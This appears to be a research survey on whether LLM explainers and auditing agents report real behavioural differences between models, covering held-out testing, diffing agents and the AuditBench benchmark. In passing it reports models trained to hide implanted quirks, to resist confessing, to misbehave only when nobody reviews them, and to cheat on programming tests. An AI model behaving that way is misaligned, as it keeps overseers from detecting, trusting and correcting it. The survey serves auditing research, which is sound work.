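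GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the models. They had the models write many different hypotheses, gave each the same weight, and told the models to choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. In a version with eight objects, the models did as well on AND rules as on OR rules when the list had enough hypotheses. The models also chose better experiments with the list, so the improvement doesn't come only from weakening their original preference.

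### Social stereotypes

Few studies directly test whether explainers propose stereotyped causes for another model's behaviour. The closest evidence comes from models explaining their own answers, where the bias can favour socially acceptable causes instead. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) reports questions on which changing people's gender or identity affected the answers of GPT-3.5 or an early Claude model. The models' explanations cited the people's behaviour and never mentioned gender or identity.

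*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar case with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one question, Helen fails the maths part of an interview and John does well, and the model answered that John is good at maths. Its answer depended partly on gender, but its explanation gave gender zero importance and exaggerated the importance of two factors that had no effect.

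LLMs can also invent group differences. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) asked people what they saw in abstract art and inkblots. Groups such as Republicans and Democrats, or extroverts and introverts, gave such similar answers that an LLM trying to tell them apart was right only 46–60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When GPT-4o mini predicted what each group would see, the predictions could be told apart 71–99.9% of the time. People's predictions exaggerated the differences much less, at 57–79%.

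GPT-4o mini is small and old, and it was one of the two models that sorted the answers into groups. Shared stereotypes would make its predictions easier to sort. Even so, training on real participants' answers didn't remove the invented differences.

An explainer might make the same mistake about a target model, for example by reporting that it is gentler with women when it is actually gentler with longer prompts. To test this, researchers could make a target model gentler when prompts are long, then give the explainer examples in which the longer prompts come from women. Replacing the users' names and genders with neutral codes, as Zhang and Li did with genes, would show how much of the error came from the stereotype.

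## How often do reported differences between models hold up on new data?

A rule that comes from a stereotype or from chance can still fit the examples that suggested it, so researchers test rules on held-out data. A careful test has six steps.

1. Split the prompts at random before anyone reads the responses. Near-copies of a prompt belong on the same side of the split. Otherwise a rule that merely describes one odd prompt will seem to hold on new data.
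2. Give the explainer the first part only, and let it propose as many rules as it likes.
3. Freeze the wording. Suppose a researcher learns that the medical rule fails on questions about exercise, and then decides that exercise was never "medical". The second part of the data has now helped to write the rule and can no longer test it.
4. Have a judge score the second part without knowing which answer the rule predicts. If the rule compares two models, the judge gets their responses unnamed and in random order, because an LLM judge may favour whichever response comes first.
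5. Work out the gap in behaviour rates, and the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. This probability is the p-value.
6. Correct for the number of claims. If 20 independent false rules each have a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass 64% of the time. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the 5% by 20, so that each rule needs a p-value below 0.25%.

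In 2022, Zhong and colleagues dealt with the order of the texts in another way. They asked their verifier whether text A fitted a description better than text B, then asked again with the texts swapped. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score for the pair was ½ × (first answer − second answer + 1). A verifier that answers yes both times scores ½, the same as guessing.

The procedure is good at removing rules that come from noise. In the invented example, a rule about gardening based on two chance warnings would fail, because the model would warn on only about 20 of 100 new gardening questions that contain no numbers.

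### The medical rule on new prompts

The medical rule is harder to remove. It had a gap of 24 percentage points when 70% of medical prompts and 30% of other prompts contained a number. If researchers split these prompts at random, both halves have roughly the same mixture, so the gap is about the same in the held-out half and the rule passes the test.

Now suppose the new prompts come from a different source, and 40% of the medical ones and 25% of the others contain a number. The warning rate is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20%, or 44%, on medical prompts and 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20%, or 35%, on the rest. The rule looked strong on the explainer's six examples, but the gap on these prompts is only nine points.

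A larger test makes the false medical rule more likely to pass, because the nine-point gap is real even though the stated cause is wrong. With 100 prompts of each kind and the usual 5% significance threshold, the rule would pass a little over a third of the time. With 1,000 of each kind, it would pass about 99% of the time.

The rule about numbers would show a 60-point gap in both collections. So when a gap changes a lot between sources of prompts, the rule may describe a side effect of the real trigger. Such a change isn't proof, because a real trigger can also work better in some settings than in others.

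Pope and colleagues compare two versions of a model and test each rule about how they differ on held-out prompts, both from the context that suggested the rule and from other contexts. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the judge scores a random response from the model the rule describes higher than a random response from the other model, so guessing gives 50%. AUC was only moderately lower in the other contexts, which suggests that many of the rules weren't peculiar to one kind of prompt. They also correct for the number of rules they test, but they treat a validated rule only as a readable sign of how the two models' responses differ on the prompts they used.

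### Early systems and their known answers

The earliest results come from comparisons of texts in general, before anyone applied the method to chatbots. To test their 2022 system, Zhong and colleagues collected 54 sets of texts that people had already sorted into two groups and described. They counted how often at least one of the system's five descriptions had the same or nearly the same meaning as a human description.

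A small version of GPT-3 alone managed this on 7% of the sets. Having a verifier choose the best five of its descriptions raised the figure to 31%, with no improvement in the proposer itself. Training the proposer for the task raised the figure to 61%, and replacing the proposer with the largest GPT-3 raised it to 76%. The verifier helped partly because the proposer sometimes described one particular text in detail, and such descriptions did badly on a larger sample.

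A human description isn't always the best standard. One of the 54 sets was a well-known collection that many researchers had used to test whether a model can recognise subjective writing. The system described it as a contrast between film reviews and plot summaries, and its makers had built it from those two kinds of text.

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues presented D5, a version in which the user also states a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They split each collection in half. The proposer and an automatic validator work on the first half, and human raters check the results on the second half.

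SYND5 is a set of 300 artificial problems for measuring how often D5 gets the right answer. In each problem, two collections differ in one way that matters to the user's goal and in one way that doesn't. For example, one collection might be mostly about sport and all in English, and the other mostly about art and all in French. If the user asks about topics, the right answer is sport, but language is the more obvious difference because it separates the collections perfectly.

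| Proposer | Goal, with validator | Goal, no validator | No goal, with validator | No goal, no validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 12% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

Without the validator, the system returned one of GPT-4's proposed rules at random, so 8% is roughly the share of those rules that gave the right answer. When the system instead returned the rule with the highest validation score, it was right more than three times as often.

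Some of the other 73% of GPT-4's answers were true. "Is in English" is a true difference between the two collections in the example, but it counts as an error because the user asked about topics. Answers close to the right one also counted as errors. SYND5 therefore measures whether a system finds one particular difference, and many answers scored as wrong would easily pass a held-out test. A validator can't fix this by itself, because it measures how well a rule separates the two collections, and the irrelevant rule, "is in English", separates them best.

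### Thirteen of 21

Zhong and colleagues also ran D5 on 675 real problems, with topics from airline reviews to presidential speeches. It produced 3,296 rules, each of which passed an automatic test on the first half of the data with a p-value no higher than 0.001. Human checks were too expensive for all of them, so the researchers picked 21 that were relevant to the goal, that people could judge without expert knowledge, and that looked likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 new texts. Paying crowd workers to rate the texts cost about $1,500.

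The researchers corrected for the number of claims with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the claims that pass, in this case to 10%. They ranked the 21 p-values from smallest to largest and compared the smallest with 1/21 of 10%, the next with 2/21 of 10%, and so on. They kept every claim up to the last one whose p-value fell below its threshold. Thirteen of the 21 claims passed, and about one of those 13 could be expected to describe a difference that doesn't exist.

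This gives a survival rate of 62%, but that is a poor guide to the other 3,275 rules. The researchers chose rules that looked likely to pass, which biases the rate upward. The small sample biases it downward, because a rule describing a true difference of eight points could easily fail on only 200 texts. The test also changed two things at once, since the texts were new and people replaced the automatic validator, whose scores only partly matched theirs.

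The gaps that survived were often small, ranging from 8 to 16 points among the five rules that the researchers describe in detail. Reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom 16 points more often than reviews of the main airline. Another rule compared two language models by how often the sentences that only one of them got right were slangy or colloquial, and found a gap of eight points. The false medical rule's gap of nine points falls within the same range.

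### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues applied held-out testing to comparisons of chatbots in February 2026. They collected one response from each of two models to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and used another 500 prompts for the test.

The researchers compared two ways of proposing rules. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of responses, software grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as one rule. The researchers discarded a group if fewer than 65% of its differences pointed to the same model.

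The second method comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). A separate language model processes all the responses, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks that model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, each with a label such as "mentions of dogs". The features that are active much more often on one model's responses become candidate rules. An LLM still writes the final wording, but comparing the features identifies the pattern. The method doesn't use the internal activity of the models being compared.

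For each held-out prompt, a judge decides whether the behaviour in the rule is stronger in model A, stronger in model B, or absent. A verdict is right if it names the same model as the rule, and wrong if it names the other one. Kempf and colleagues turn the verdicts into two measures:

- frequency = (right + wrong) ÷ all prompts
- accuracy = right ÷ (right + wrong)

Some earlier work used a single score, which in these terms is (right − wrong) ÷ all prompts. The right verdicts are a share frequency × accuracy of all prompts, and the wrong ones are a share frequency × (1 − accuracy), so the difference between them is

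composite = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

Two rules can have the same composite score but very different statistical support. Suppose one rule applies to 10% of prompts and is always right, while another applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The first scores 0.1 × 1 and the second 1 × 0.1, so both get 10%. On 500 prompts, the first rule gives 50 right verdicts and no wrong ones, a result coin tosses would produce about once in a quadrillion attempts. The second gives 275 right and 225 wrong, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 1.4% of the time. If an explainer had proposed 20 rules, the first would easily pass a Bonferroni correction, but the second would fail.

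The table gives six of the LLM-based method's rules, with composites calculated from the formula. The first three compare Qwen-2.5-7B with a copy that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. Such training can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. The last three compare the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview.

| Rule | Accuracy | Frequency | Composite |
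|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Trained Qwen gives much shorter responses | 94.2% | 82.6% | 73% |
| Trained Qwen makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% | 17% |
| Gemini preview uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Stable Gemini prefers continuous narrative | 84.6% | 15.6% | 11% |
| Gemini preview uses clear headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% | 35% |

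The rules about tables and narrative have the same composite, but the judge contradicted the table rule on 2 prompts and the narrative rule on 12.

The rule about harmful advice has the lowest composite of the six, although it is the one a safety team would most want to know about. The judge saw the behaviour on 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%) and attributed it to the trained model every time. With only 17 examples, the true accuracy could be as low as 84%, by the calculation for examples without an exception. The frequency is probably low because few everyday conversations invite dangerous advice. It would presumably be much higher on questions about investments, so the 3.4% depends on the prompts as much as on the model.

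High frequencies are also easy to misread, because the judge is told to answer "neither" only if it still can't separate the responses after applying four tie-breakers. The frequency for headings and sections means that the judge found one response at least slightly better organised than the other in 87.4% of comparisons, not that 87.4% of responses had headings.

### Checks by counting

Some rules can be checked without an LLM judge. Kempf and colleagues measured the length of the Qwen models' responses, which averaged 68 tokens for the trained copy and 496 for the original. For Gemini, they searched the responses for the symbols that make up tables and for LaTeX, a notation for mathematical formulas. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's, and LaTeX appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%, respectively. Google had not documented either change.

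The increase in tables is 13.2 points, close to the 11.4% of prompts on which the judge saw a difference. This agreement is good evidence for the rule, because a program that counts symbols doesn't have an LLM judge's biases. But counting symbols works best for the least interesting rules. The three LLMs that rated how interesting each rule was gave the table rule 1 out of 5, the lowest score. A text search can't determine whether a response is "narrative-driven".

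### Large and small differences

The rules' average held-out accuracy was above 87% with both methods for the trained Qwen and for a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman, although no rule mentioned that assumption. For the two Gemini versions, the average was 63.4% with the LLM-based method and 72.3% with the SAE-based one.

An average of 63.4% is weak, since a judge that guessed would be right half the time. The three Gemini rules in the table are all above that average, so some of the others must be well below it. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the differences between the Gemini versions are subtler, or depend more on context, than those training produced in the other two models. That is consistent with the low average. When two models barely differ, the explainer still returns a list of rules, but a larger share of them come from chance patterns in the sample.

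The averages would probably be lower without an earlier filter. Before the held-out test, the judge scores every rule on the 1,000 prompts that produced it, and the researchers drop the rules that the judge contradicts. The share of rules that pass is called the acceptance rate. It was usually higher for the LLM-based method, by a wide margin for Gemma. A low rate counts against a method because many of its rules don't fit even their own examples. A high rate is weaker evidence in a method's favour, since a rule based on a chance pattern will also fit the examples in which the pattern occurred.

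### Verification without new data

Jiang and colleagues also report how often proposed rules pass a check, but they run the check on the same responses that suggested the rules. A judge decides whether each response has the relevant property. A rule counts as valid if the share of responses with that property is more than one percentage point higher for the model the rule describes.

They made six comparisons. In three, they compared Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B or Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine other leading models to find out what was distinctive about it. In the fourth, they compared LLaVA-Next, which can process images, with Vicuna-7B, the text model its developers built it from. In the last two, they compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to programming problems with and without a note that it was being evaluated or deployed. The SAE-based method and two LLM-based methods each proposed up to ten rules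 per comparison.

The SAE-based rules passed more often than the LLM-based ones in the three comparisons with many models, and about as often in the other three. Jiang and colleagues think LLMs lose detail when they summarise a long list of differences, and that it's hard to write a summary that still picks out one model among ten. An SAE's features are fixed in advance, so they are easy to add up across thousands of responses.

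A false rule can easily pass a one-percentage-point threshold by chance. Suppose two models show a trait equally often, in 20% of responses, and a judge checks 1,000 independent responses from each. The gap will exceed one point in the predicted direction about 28% of the time. A rule proposed after seeing those responses is even more likely to pass, because a chance gap would have drawn attention to the trait. In the comparisons with many models, the target model must show the trait more often than each of the nine others. If all ten models were the same, the target would come first only one time in ten, so far fewer false rules would pass. The methods may have looked alike in the easier comparisons partly because weak rules passed whichever method proposed them.

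Some of the valid rules were weak. For example, an LLM reported that LLaVA-Next sometimes tries to fulfil problematic requests or refuses them on ethical grounds, which covers most of what a model can do with such a request. The rule passed with a gap of 1.1 points, or about 11 responses in 1,000.

Other rules described differences far too large to be noise. Grok-4 ended its responses with an offer of further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the model with the second-highest rate. One of the LLM-based methods found the same 46-point gap.

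LLMs also did well when the true difference was known and simple. Jiang and colleagues compared descriptions of films from different genres, and model responses written in different tones. They scored an answer 1 if it matched the known difference and 0.5 if it was related. When asked for the top difference, GPT-5 averaged 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones, while the SAE-based method averaged 0.75 and 0.80.

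### The same texts in a different order

A related test is to ask an LLM the same question twice. Jiang and colleagues planted a few unusual texts in a large collection so that certain features occurred together. They asked an LLM for up to ten pairs of features that tend to appear in the same text. With ten planted texts of a kind among 990 ordinary ones, the LLM found the patterns with the texts in some orders and missed them in others, even at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output.

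In a larger test, they divided 10,000 texts into ten batches of 1,000 and counted the batches in which the LLM found each pattern.

| Planted pattern | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian with emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball rules with slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Conservative economics in an academic tone | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
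| Economics with conservative opinions | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

At 0.2%, an average batch held only two planted texts, so the misses are unsurprising. At 1%, it held about ten, but the LLM still found the patterns in only 19 of 40 attempts. The limit of ten answers may explain some of the misses, because real patterns in the ordinary texts can also take up places on the list.

If an explainer reports no differences, there may therefore still be some to find. A held-out test can't reveal them, because it only checks rules that somebody has proposed. Reshuffling the same data doesn't replace new data either, because a chance pattern in the collection is there in every order, and an explainer may report it every time.

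### A rule that changed on new prompts

New prompts can also correct a rule. In the training data for Tulu-3, an open model, Jiang and colleagues found that prompts with maths, lists or LaTeX tended to have responses containing the word "hope". The responses to the maths problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". An LLM that proposed 100 patterns in the same data missed this one.

Tulu-3 learned to use the phrase mainly when a question had several parts and described a character. The researchers found this by generating new questions that varied in subject, number of parts and whether they described a character. Tulu-3 also used the phrase on some programming questions with both features, and used it less often on questions with neither. The obvious explanation, that Tulu-3 uses the phrase when it answers maths questions, would have passed a held-out test on the training data but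 been partly wrong about the trigger.

In another case, the researchers noticed in 1,000 ordinary conversations that newer OpenAI models seemed more likely to describe objects as if they were alive when a user asked for role-play. They then tested this on 185 new role-play prompts written by GPT-4o. The newer the model, the more often it did this, and GPT-5 did it almost every time. The result is convincing for this rule, but the researchers chose it from about 70 candidates largely because it interested them, so we can't infer much about the others.

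### Why the percentages can't be pooled

It would be convenient to average these results into one survival rate, but they count different things.

| Work | Result | What the number counts | Data for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 2022 | 76% | Sets of texts for which one of five descriptions came close to a human one | Comparison with human descriptions |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2023 (SYND5) | 27% | Problems for which the top rule matched the planted answer | Comparison with the planted answer |
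| Zhong and colleagues, 2023 (real problems) | 13 of 21 | Hand-picked rules with a significant gap | New texts, human raters |
| Kempf and colleagues | 63% to over 87% | Verdicts that named the right model, averaged over rules | New prompts, LLM judge |
| Jiang and colleagues | Varies by comparison | Rules with a gap of more than one point | The same responses, LLM judge |

The 87% is an average accuracy across rules, and is easy to misread as the share of rules that are true. If each of ten rules was right on 87% of the prompts where it applied, the average would be 87% and all ten would describe real differences. The average would also be about 87% if seven rules were always right and three were right 57% of the time, but those three might be noise.

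A worthless rule would also score differently on each measure. It would get 50% for accuracy, close to zero for matching a planted answer, and anywhere from a few per cent to 30% or more for passing a one-point threshold, depending on the number of models and responses. A score of 60% is therefore poor for accuracy but would be very good for matching a planted answer.

Whether a reported difference holds up depends as much on the models being compared as on the explainer. The trained Qwen's responses were about a seventh as long as the original's, so almost any rule about brevity or missing detail was bound to hold. The same explainer did much worse when comparing two versions of Gemini. Most of the models that proposed rules are also old, ranging from GPT-3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and current models may well propose better ones.

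To calculate a usable survival rate, researchers would need to take every rule an explainer proposed, before any filtering, and test it on new prompts with the same judge and threshold. They would also need to run the whole procedure on two copies of one model to learn how many rules pass when the models don't differ.

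## What do agents report when they can question the model themselves?

An agent that writes its own prompts can find differences that a fixed set of prompts would miss. In the invented example, an agent that suspected the medical rule could ask about ibuprofen and coffee, get several replies without a warning and drop the rule. But because the agent chooses what to ask and when to stop, it could instead ask ten more questions about doses and grow more confident in the false rule.

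The choice of when to stop can by itself lead an agent to report false differences. Suppose an agent compares two copies of the same model, tries a new idea each turn for up to ten turns, and stops as soon as an idea passes a test with a 5% false positive rate. It will report a false difference in 40% of its investigations. If each idea must also pass a second test on new responses, the combined false positive rate is 0.25% per idea, and false reports fall to about 2.5% of investigations.

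### Starting from the assumption that nothing differs

Google DeepMind's 2026 agent has instructions meant to prevent such reports. It must assume that the two models are identical and reject that assumption only at the 5% significance level. Once it has an idea, it should try different prompts, look for cases where the idea fails and run some final checks. If no idea passes, it must report that it found no difference. The agent has ten turns and can request up to five samples at a time. The team ran it 50 times, each time from a different starting prompt written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, such as "What is the capital city of Australia?"

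These instructions don't limit how many ideas the agent may try, and an LLM told to use a 5% threshold may not calculate anything. The team therefore measured the false positive rate by running the test on two copies of one model. Google DeepMind describes the rate as generally low and suspects that more work could reduce it further. If the rate were 5%, two or three of the 50 investigations would end in a false report.

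This test is unusually easy to score because the models are identical, so any difference an agent reports is false. But it catches only false rules that come from noise. It can't show whether an agent would misidentify the trigger for a real difference. An agent that always answered "no difference" would also get a perfect score, so the test is informative only alongside others in which the models do differ.

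When the models did differ, the agent reported nearly 50 findings from 50 investigations, and the differences held up when the team spot-checked them. They included two that few people would have thought to write a test for. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often called him Elias Thorne.

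Some of the findings are stronger than a short investigation can support. One is that Gemini 3 Flash meets an exact word or character count "every single time". After five replies without an exception, the true exception rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Even after 50, it could be as high as 6%. Another finding is that Gemini 2.5 Flash misreads some Python code because it applies formatting rules to the user's prompt. The agent sees only the models' replies, so this cause is a guess, even if it fits them well.

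### Right behaviour, wrong trigger

To test the agent against known answers, Google DeepMind gave one of two otherwise identical models a hidden instruction to reply in French, avoid the letter "e" or write in British English. Software added the instruction only when another LLM confirmed that the prompt contained a chosen trigger. The team combined these three behaviours with seven triggers, some much more common than others in the 50 starting prompts.

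| Trigger | Starting prompts that contain it |
|---|---|
| The prompt is in English | 50 |
| The prompt is under 30 words | 50 |
| The prompt gives a direct command | 34 |
| The prompt contains a number or digit | 22 |
| The prompt puts specific text in quotation marks | 6 |
| The prompt mentions an animal | 4 |
| The prompt contains spelling errors | 0 |

The agent often found all or part of the answer, but it was better at naming the behaviour than the trigger. Google DeepMind warns that this may depend on the particular triggers and behaviours it chose, but there are also general reasons to expect it. A single French reply to an English question reveals the behaviour, whereas finding the trigger requires comparing prompts with and without it. If the agent's own prompts mentioned animals as rarely as the starting prompts do, a set of ten would include no animal 43% of the time. A trigger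 that is always present is also hard to find, because the agent has to think of removing it. For example, one model converted American spellings to British ones when the prompt was in English. The agent noticed the conversion but reported that it happened whenever the model generated text.

The agent earned full marks when the model replied in French to prompts under 30 words. All the starting prompts were that short, so the agent had to write longer ones to find the limit. It reported that the model replied in French up to about 175 characters and in English above about 180. This rule is nearly right because an English word takes up about six characters, including the space, so 30 words come to about 180. It is still slightly false because the trigger counts words. A prompt of 35 short words can stay below 175 characters, and the agent's rule would then wrongly predict a French reply.

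In one case, the agent completely missed that spelling errors triggered British English. No starting prompt contained a spelling error, and the agent had no particular reason to make one. It reported instead that one model confirmed it was Gemini when asked, while the other called itself a large language model trained by Google. The question "Are you Gemini?" contains no spelling error, so the hidden instruction should have been absent and the two models should have behaved alike. The difference may have been noise, or it may have come from an extra instruction never to reveal the hidden prompt, which could have made the model more guarded about its identity.

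A report's score doesn't always match its accuracy. In a test with subtler behaviours, one model changed its usual indentation in Python code when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported the changed indentation but not the trigger, and received half marks, although its rule is wrong for every prompt that doesn't mention an animal. A second agent, which could question only one model, reported that the model reuses names in stories, such as Barnaby for cats and dogs. This report scored zero but may well be true.

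### The Gemma model that assumed its user was a woman

The scoring is even harder to interpret when researchers implant a behaviour by training. The Gemma model in the earlier comparison had learned to assume that its user was a woman, for example when someone asked what to wear to a wedding. Google DeepMind's agent compared it with the original Gemma and reported that the trained model wrote short, single-paragraph replies, gave code without formatting or explanation, and offered support in sensitive situations without mentioning that it was an AI. None of these findings concerned the user's gender, but the several that the team spot-checked seemed to be true.

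Kempf and colleagues had the same experience with their two methods that use fixed prompts. One rule from the LLM-based method was that the trained model's replies were shorter. The judge saw a difference on 83% of the held-out prompts, and the rule was right in 97.3% of those cases. Other rules described repetition and invented facts. All of these were real side effects of the training.

Kempf and colleagues investigated why both methods had missed the gender assumption. They first confirmed that the model did make it when asked questions like the one about the wedding. They then had an LLM rate their 1,000 prompts, and it rated only 57 as likely to reveal such an assumption. On those 57, both the trained and the original model assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of replies, and the original did so slightly more often. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts also showed no significant difference.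 A report that the trained model assumes a female user more often would therefore have been a false regularity on these prompts.

The judge was also unreliable. Two replies about travel to Morocco advised modest clothing, "especially for women", in nearly the same words, but the judge labelled one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral.

Google DeepMind's agent could have asked about wedding outfits, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain what it missed. Its instructions may explain it, because they allow the agent to stop as soon as it has validated one difference, and its final report has room for only one. The trained model's replies were so much shorter that almost any opening prompt would have revealed a difference that could pass every check. After that, the agent had little reason to look for what else the training changed.

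### The explainer's error or the test's?

Google DeepMind attributes the problem to the test, arguing that models with implanted behaviours also change in other ways, some more noticeable than the intended one. A reader of its post suggested that this happened because the examples used to train Gemma were themselves short and plain. The reader proposed having the original model write the training examples while instructed that the user is female, so that the trained model would keep the original's usual style.

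*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) supports the complaint about side effects. It re-examined 80 of the small models that Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues had trained to follow hidden yes-or-no rules. The models' chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had changed noticeably. A different training method recovered much of the loss.

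Such damage doesn't always make an implanted behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues also trained 163 models with medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an agent investigate them. Models with a racial bias tended to reveal more about it when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, while models with a gender bias tended to reveal less when they had kept more of their chat quality. These correlations don't establish that the damage itself helped or hindered the agent.

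Some implanted behaviours hardly appear in ordinary conversation. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when a system prompt indicated that nobody would review the reply. They tried ten techniques for exposing the behaviour and sampled 100 replies per technique from each model. These replies showed the behaviour no more often than replies from control models in which it had not been implanted. An agent questioning one of the five trained models would have to try that kind of system prompt to observe the behaviour.

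Kane and colleagues detected the behaviours by briefly training each model on examples of the misbehaviour, updating only a small share of its parameters. Models that already had the hidden behaviour generally learned it faster than the controls. This method requires someone to suspect the behaviour first, whereas an agent has to work out what to suspect.

The reports in the Gemma case were true but incomplete, so the explainer did not state a false regularity. They would mislead only a reader who took the shorter replies to be the whole effect of the training, or its purpose. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* criticises the test because comparing a trained model with its original version doesn't isolate the unusual behaviours that auditors want to find. That criticism is fair, but the agent's approach is also flawed. Training changes many things in real models too,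 and an agent that stops at the most obvious change would miss a dangerous one.

### AuditBench: finding something that is known to be there

In Sheshadri and colleagues' *AuditBench*, the agent knows from the start that the target model has an implanted behaviour. The 56 target models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with each of 14 behaviours implanted in four ways. The researchers trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and half on documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive replies or by a method that also penalises confessions.

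The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It can make up to ten final predictions per run, and the run counts as a success if another LLM decides that any of them captures the implanted behaviour. The table shows overall success rates for plain chat and for some of the tools the researchers added to it.

| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
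|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, prompts written in batches | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, prompts written in batches | 53.2% |
| Target continues a reply already begun for it, prompts written in batches | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Anthropic's auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Changes to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

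The three best tools use a second LLM to write up to 100 varied prompts at once. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than plain chat, with success rates of about 35%. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation without the second LLM, the agent never used text continuation.

The clearest example of the benefit of looking in more places is a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found this behaviour through plain chat, because nothing prompted the agent to claim to work at Anthropic. When a tool had the target model write the user's messages, some of the invented users said they were from Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

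The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then trained to imitate evasive replies, but in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. On the latter models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small, older model, so current agents may do better.

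### What the wrong guesses look like

Agents sometimes mistook an unfamiliar behaviour for a familiar one. One implanted behaviour makes the model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents took it for sycophancy.

Other guesses come from evidence that draws the agent's attention to the wrong place. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it asked the target about a third as many questions as it did in plain-chat runs. In half of the runs with summaries, it used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which almost never came up in plain chat. The effect varied by behaviour. The agent recognised a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without it, but it recognised a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without it.

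The tool meant to make target models more honest often led them to report faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those false leads.

An agent can also have good evidence and fail to find the rule behind it. Some models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. One tool showed agents internal features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't test for the cheating.

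### The guesses that nobody counts

*AuditBench*'s success rate doesn't count the wrong guesses on a successful list. Sheshadri and colleagues also encourage long lists by telling the agent to come close to the limit if the evidence supports that many candidates, and to keep less certain ones. If every run produced ten predictions and at most one was correct, the 35.5% success rate with plain chat would mean that fewer than 4% of predictions named the implanted behaviour. Even with the best tool, the share would be about 6%. Ten independent guesses with a 5% chance each would succeed 40% of the time, more often than the agent did with plain chat.

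Some of the remaining predictions may be true. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they didn't remove the quirks Llama already had, so an agent may report a real problem that nobody implanted. The success rate doesn't separate such reports from false ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues had an LLM scan 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations of the first set of trained models, looking for behaviours that nobody had implanted. One such behaviour was real. Some models continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. This appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost always with models penalised for confessing. The researchers traced it to an error in the training data, fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

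None of the other unexpected behaviours could be reliably reproduced. They appeared in less than 1% of about 17,000 new samples. The models had apparently done these things once or twice without any real tendency to do them, and an agent that generalises from a single odd reply like this can report a false regularity. The scan covered whole transcripts, not just the agent's final predictions, so it doesn't provide a false positive rate for the predictions.

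*GUITAR-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark from a neighbouring field, shows how to measure the accuracy of agents' reports. It tests agents that search apps for planted defects, and measures both precision, the share of an agent's reports that match a planted defect, and the share of planted defects that the agent finds. The researchers also examined 20 unmatched reports per agent to separate real defects they hadn't planted from false alarms. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the Opus model, filed fewer reports than Opus in a simpler set-up (237 compared with 383), but had higher precision and found a larger share of the planted defects.

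*AuditBench* could use the same method by sampling unmatched predictions and testing each on new prompts. It could also run the agent on the original Llama model for comparison, since any behaviour the agent reports there can't come from the implanting. The clinical audit described earlier made the same kind of comparison.

Google DeepMind expects that false reports would fall substantially if one agent proposed the differences and another, starting afresh, tested them, much as in Pope and colleagues' system. An agent that does both may choose test prompts on which its own idea is likely to succeed.

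## How can edited prompts separate a cause from a coincidence?

The medical rule can pass a held-out test and still be wrong about the cause, because users' medical prompts contain numbers more often than their other prompts. Someone who already suspected the numbers could compare medical and other prompts that have none, but someone who hasn't thought of numbers needs that test more and wouldn't know to run it.

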